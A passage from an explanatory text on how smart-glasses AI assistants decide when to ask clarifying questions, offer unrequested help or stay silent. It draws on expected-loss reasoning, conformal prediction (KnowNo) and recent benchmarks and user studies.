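Asking "The oil, the vinegar or the soy sauce?" would cut the expected loss from 5 to 0, for a net value of 4 after subtracting the loss of 1 from asking. Asking "The olive oil?" has a net value of 3. Half the time the wearer says "no", which leaves a probability of 0.8 for the vinegar and 0.2 for the soy sauce, so guessing the vinegar then has an expected loss of 2. The net value would be higher if the wearer also named the right item, as in "no, the vinegar".

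Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons.

A question also has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. If the shop sells the oil in only one size, the assistant has no reason to ask about size. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help people plan, scores each hidden fact by how much worse the plan could turn out if the agent never learns it. The benchmark includes facts that make no difference, to catch agents that ask about everything.

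The calculation relies on three assumptions, and each can fail:

- **The costs are known.** A question costs more when the wearer is on the phone, and a wrong bottle matters more an hour before guests arrive.
- **The probabilities are calibrated.** In the map experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 91% confidence but was right 74% of the time. At 91%, buying has an expected loss of 0.9 and looks cheaper than asking. At 74%, the loss is 2.6.
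- **The question settles the matter.** If there is a 20% chance that the assistant still has the wrong bottle after the answer, asking costs 3 in total. That still beats 5, but it would no longer beat buying at 75% confidence.

### Recognising the need to ask

An assistant can't decide whether to ask a clarifying question unless it notices that the request is ambiguous. In *Clarify or Answer* (2026), a vision-language model with ordinary prompting gave wrong answers to most ambiguous questions about pictures instead of asking for clarification. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that larger models, better prompts and more reasoning brought only superficial gains, because the models relied more on the wording of the question than on what they saw. For example, "How much is left in the bottle?" sounds clear but is ambiguous if there are three bottles on the counter.

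*CLUE* (2026) describes two common ways to detect ambiguity. A program can check whether several objects fit the request, or it can measure how unsure the model is. The best-known method of the second kind is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed for robots. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask. KnowNo decides as follows:

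1. A language model proposes four possible actions. The program adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.
2. Before the robot goes into use, its designers collect a few hundred example situations (400 in the paper) and label the correct action in each. They choose a target success rate, such as 85%, and find a cut-off score that the correct action reaches in roughly that share of the examples.
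3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that scores above the cut-off.
4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose among them.

This technique is called conformal prediction. Written as a formula, the set of remaining actions C satisfies

P(correct action is in C) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the error rate the designers accept. With a cut-off of 0.15, the assistant in the kitchen would drop the soy sauce and ask, "The oil or the vinegar?"

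On a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo completed 76% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. A rule that used the model's raw scores without this calibration completed 75% but asked in 81%, and a robot that never asked completed 51%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but only because the robot asks more often. With GPT-3.5, for example, it needed help in 86% of cases.

The guarantee assumes that the robot's description of the scene is correct, that the person answers reliably, and that new situations resemble the examples. If the robot mistakes the vinegar for soy sauce, the right option may not be on its list. KnowNo limits how often the robot is wrong but doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. An assistant with an 85% success target would accept the same error rate when making a $60 purchase as when adding a note to a list.

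Sometimes an assistant needs a better view rather than an answer from the wearer. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) points out that a person's answer can help a robot choose among objects it has seen, but can't add one it hasn't seen. The robot should therefore move and look again before it asks. Glasses can't move by themselves, but the assistant can ask the wearer to turn a bottle so that the label faces the camera.

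### The Plug-and-Play Clarifier

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Clarifier*, built a system that can ask for either kind of help. It works with existing models without retraining them, and has a separate module for each source of confusion:

- **Words:** A language model lists what it knows about the request and what is missing, ranks the missing items by importance, and asks about the top one. It repeats this until nothing important is missing. For "Is this a good gift?", it might ask who the gift is for.
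- **Image quality:** An object detector finds the thing the user is asking about. The program then checks whether the object is too small, too large, cut off or blurred, and gives instructions such as "hold steady".
- **Pointing:** The program estimates the depth of each part of the picture, extends a line from the finger into the scene, and crops the picture to the hand and whatever the line hits. A vision-language model then answers from the crop.

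The word module helped small models most. On a test of judging whether a request was vague, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 24% to 53%, and that of the much larger Llama-3.1-405B from 55% to 60%. If the test requires only a yes or no answer, even the improved scores may not be far above guessing.

The researchers tested the other two modules on 1,000 samples captured with smart glasses. With the module for flawed pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the right advice for fixing them 65% of the time, up from 46% without it. The eight models tested gained 12 to 21 points. The pointing module added only three to seven points, taking Gemini from 67% to 73%. This module failed most often on thin or reflective objects, such as a glass oil bottle, where a bad depth estimate let the pointing line pass straight through.

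Yang and colleagues later built the Clarifier into Egocentric Co-Pilot. When that assistant is unsure, it compares how useful each interpretation would be with how useful asking would be, allowing for the effort a question takes. As in the calculation above, "ask" is one more option alongside "the oil" and "the vinegar".

### Showing what the assistant has understood

An assistant can also let the wearer check its interpretation without asking a full question. It can name the object while it goes ahead ("adding the olive oil"), highlight the object on a display, or ask for confirmation and wait ("shall I buy the olive oil?"). If the wearer doesn't hear the assistant name the oil, the oil still goes on the list, whereas an assistant waiting for confirmation does nothing. Confirmation therefore suits actions that are hard to undo.

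Existing systems also offer ways to repair a mistake. Gao and colleagues describe a system whose wearer can use a ring to dismiss a suggestion or ask a follow-up question. Users of LifeInsight, a camera assistant for blind and low-vision people, can rephrase a question or move the camera and try again.

Highlighting is quick because the wearer sees at once which bottle the assistant has picked. *Seeing Eye to Eye* (Teng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Eye2Eye, a prototype for the Apple Vision Pro headset that highlights or labels the object it infers the user means. It responds to speech, to a gaze that stays on one object for at least six seconds, and to a hand that largely overlaps an object. It also keeps a "card" for each object, which records what the user seemed to want, how the assistant responded and whether that worked. If the user says "not this one, the one next to it", the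 system updates the card.

Sixty people aged 21 to 28 made coffee with an espresso machine, sorted ten books by their own rules and looked for faults on a circuit board. Half used Eye2Eye, and the others used the same headset and models without its highlighting, cards and other additions.

| Average per task | Eye2Eye | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Turns containing an error | 4.5% | 10.6% |
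| Turns spent on clarification | 0.57 | 1.11 |
| Time | 330 s | 345 s |
| Time for the books alone | 354 s | 309 s |

Eye2Eye more than halved the error rate and almost halved the number of clarifications. The paper's abstract also reports a significant time saving, but the analysis in its results section found none. With the books, people often decided before the system finished its four or five seconds of processing, and the late highlight distracted them.

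The study can't show how much of the improvement came from highlighting, because the comparison system also lacked the memory cards. The interviews suggest highlighting helped. One participant said that with the comparison system they kept rotating the circuit board because they couldn't tell what the assistant had seen. Others complained that Eye2Eye reacted to stray glances, or to objects they happened to be holding. When the system guessed wrong, they went back to plain speech.

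### Help that nobody asked for

An assistant should usually stay silent when the wearer hasn't made a request. One that looks for chances to help has to judge whether the wearer needs help and whether this is a good moment to offer it.

In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tracked people's gaze for signs of difficulty as they read short passages wearing Project Aria glasses. Every half second, GPT-4.1 received an image with the gaze point marked and noted what the person was looking at. It then searched these notes for patterns such as rereading, and a voice assistant used the results to offer help. For comparison, each person also read a passage with an assistant that predicted the hard parts from the text alone.

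The 36 people in the analysis recalled 96.3% of the facts tested after help based on gaze and 88.9% after help based on the text. Each passage had only three such facts, so the difference across the group was eight facts out of 108. The study found no reliable improvement on definitions or deeper understanding.

The assistant sometimes misinterpreted people's eye movements. One participant said it treated passages they had reread as ones they had struggled with, "but actually those were the parts I understood the best".

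In early trials, the assistant interrupted people while they were reading, which frustrated them even when it had correctly identified a problem. The researchers therefore made it wait until the end of the passage. An assistant in a kitchen could likewise wait until after dinner to mention the nearly empty oil bottle.

*Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced EgoServe, a benchmark that tests timing over much longer recordings. It has about 128 hours of first-person video and 3,437 moments when help would be useful, in ten categories that range from safety alerts to advice about habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the moments from existing human annotations, and two people checked them. A model gets credit only if it offers the right category of help within 10 to 60 seconds of the right moment, depending on the recording.

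The best system, EgoMemo, combined GPT-5-mini with a searchable memory of past events. Its F1 score was 8.0 out of 100, compared with 4.7 for GPT-5-mini alone. On average across the categories, EgoMemo found 17.8% of the moments, and only 9.4% of its offers were correct. It found almost half of the safety hazards, but about 14 in 15 of its safety alerts were wrong.

These figures probably understate how good the system would seem to a wearer, because an offer that isn't on the list counts as wrong even if the wearer would have liked it. But when EgoIntrospect asked wearers themselves, they accepted only about one offer in twelve.

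If only one alert in 15 is right, the assistant should speak only if a missed alert is at least 14 times as bad as an unnecessary one. Failing to warn about a pan on fire may well be that bad, but failing to suggest a better knife is not.

Models also differ in which mistake they make more often. *EgoArgus* (Tang, Liu and Yen, 2026) tested this with generated first-person videos and dialogue. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite missed 14% of the safety problems and interrupted in 32% of the harmless scenes, while Qwen3.5 Plus missed 30% and interrupted in 11%. Both tended to speak about two seconds too early, when there may not yet be enough evidence of a problem.

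Newer benchmarks include silence as an explicit option. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a smart-glasses assistant must choose at every turn whether to stay silent, say something useful, correct a mistake or declare the task finished. *EgoPro-Bench* (2026) also treats silence as correct when a situation matches something in the assistant's memory but hasn't changed, so that the assistant doesn't keep repeating the same advice.

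### Do questions defeat the purpose?

People wear an assistant partly to keep their hands and attention free. An assistant that asked for help with two thirds of its tasks, as KnowNo's robot did in the office kitchen, would be tiresome to wear. It may need to ask fewer questions when the wearer can easily undo what it does.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. Its system, REVOIR, generates several guesses about what the user might want, simulates the user's answer to a question, and asks only if the likely improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did slightly better than a version that always asked.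 In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, REVOIR often estimated that asking first would bring no benefit. However, a language model played the user in these tests, so they didn't cover cases where a person can't hear the assistant over background noise.

An action is reversible in practice only if the wearer notices the mistake in time. Suppose the assistant says "ordering the olive oil", and the wearer can cancel within half an hour. A mistake costs 1.5 if the wearer catches it and 10 if not. In the coffee-shop study, people tried to correct about 84% of wrong selections after hearing a description. At that rate, a mistake costs

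0.84 × 1.5 + 0.16 × 10 ≈ 2.9

on average. With a 0.5 chance of being wrong, ordering has an expected loss of about 1.4, so the assistant should still ask. But it now needs to be only about 65% sure to go ahead, compared with 90% when the wearer can't cancel. The reply is therefore sound, but a cancel button removes only some of the questions.

The assistant can also postpone a question. It could add the oil to the shopping basket without buying it, and ask about it when the wearer next checks the basket. This wouldn't help someone who needs the oil tonight.

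### What the wearer didn't notice or mean to show

Suppose the wearer says "we're out of oil, order more" but hasn't noticed the full bottle behind the toaster. The assistant should mention the bottle and ask whether they still want more, rather than silently cancel the order, because they may want a spare. Asking takes a few seconds and leaves the decision to them.

To do this, the assistant has to trust the video over the wearer's words, which current models do badly. In EgoArgus, models answered 63% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the dialogue and the video were consistent, but 18.5% when the dialogue contradicted the video, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. When the researchers removed the misleading dialogue, four of the models improved by 34 to 43 points, so they could often get the right answer from the video.

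Things the wearer didn't mean to show are harder to handle. Yuan and colleagues list privacy exposure and inappropriate interruption among the risks of letting glasses act for their wearers. Suppose the wearer holds up a carton of grapefruit juice in front of a guest and says "order more of this." A leaflet on the counter shows that the wearer takes a medicine that grapefruit can make dangerous. The wearer didn't mean to show the assistant the leaflet and may not want the guest to know about the medicine.

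An assistant that ignores the leaflet's warning about the juice may help the wearer harm themselves, but reading the warning aloud would reveal the medicine to the guest. Refusing the order without explanation would only confuse the wearer. The assistant could hold the order and send the reason to the wearer's phone. The delay would be a minor inconvenience, and the wearer could decide whether to go ahead, since they may already know about the risk or be buying the juice for someone else.

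The assistant has good reason to use the leaflet because the possible harm is serious and the leaflet is directly relevant to the request. It would have much less reason to switch to a cheaper juice because of a bank letter it had read on the same counter. The wearer might never learn why the brand had changed, and so couldn't correct the assistant's assumption about their finances.
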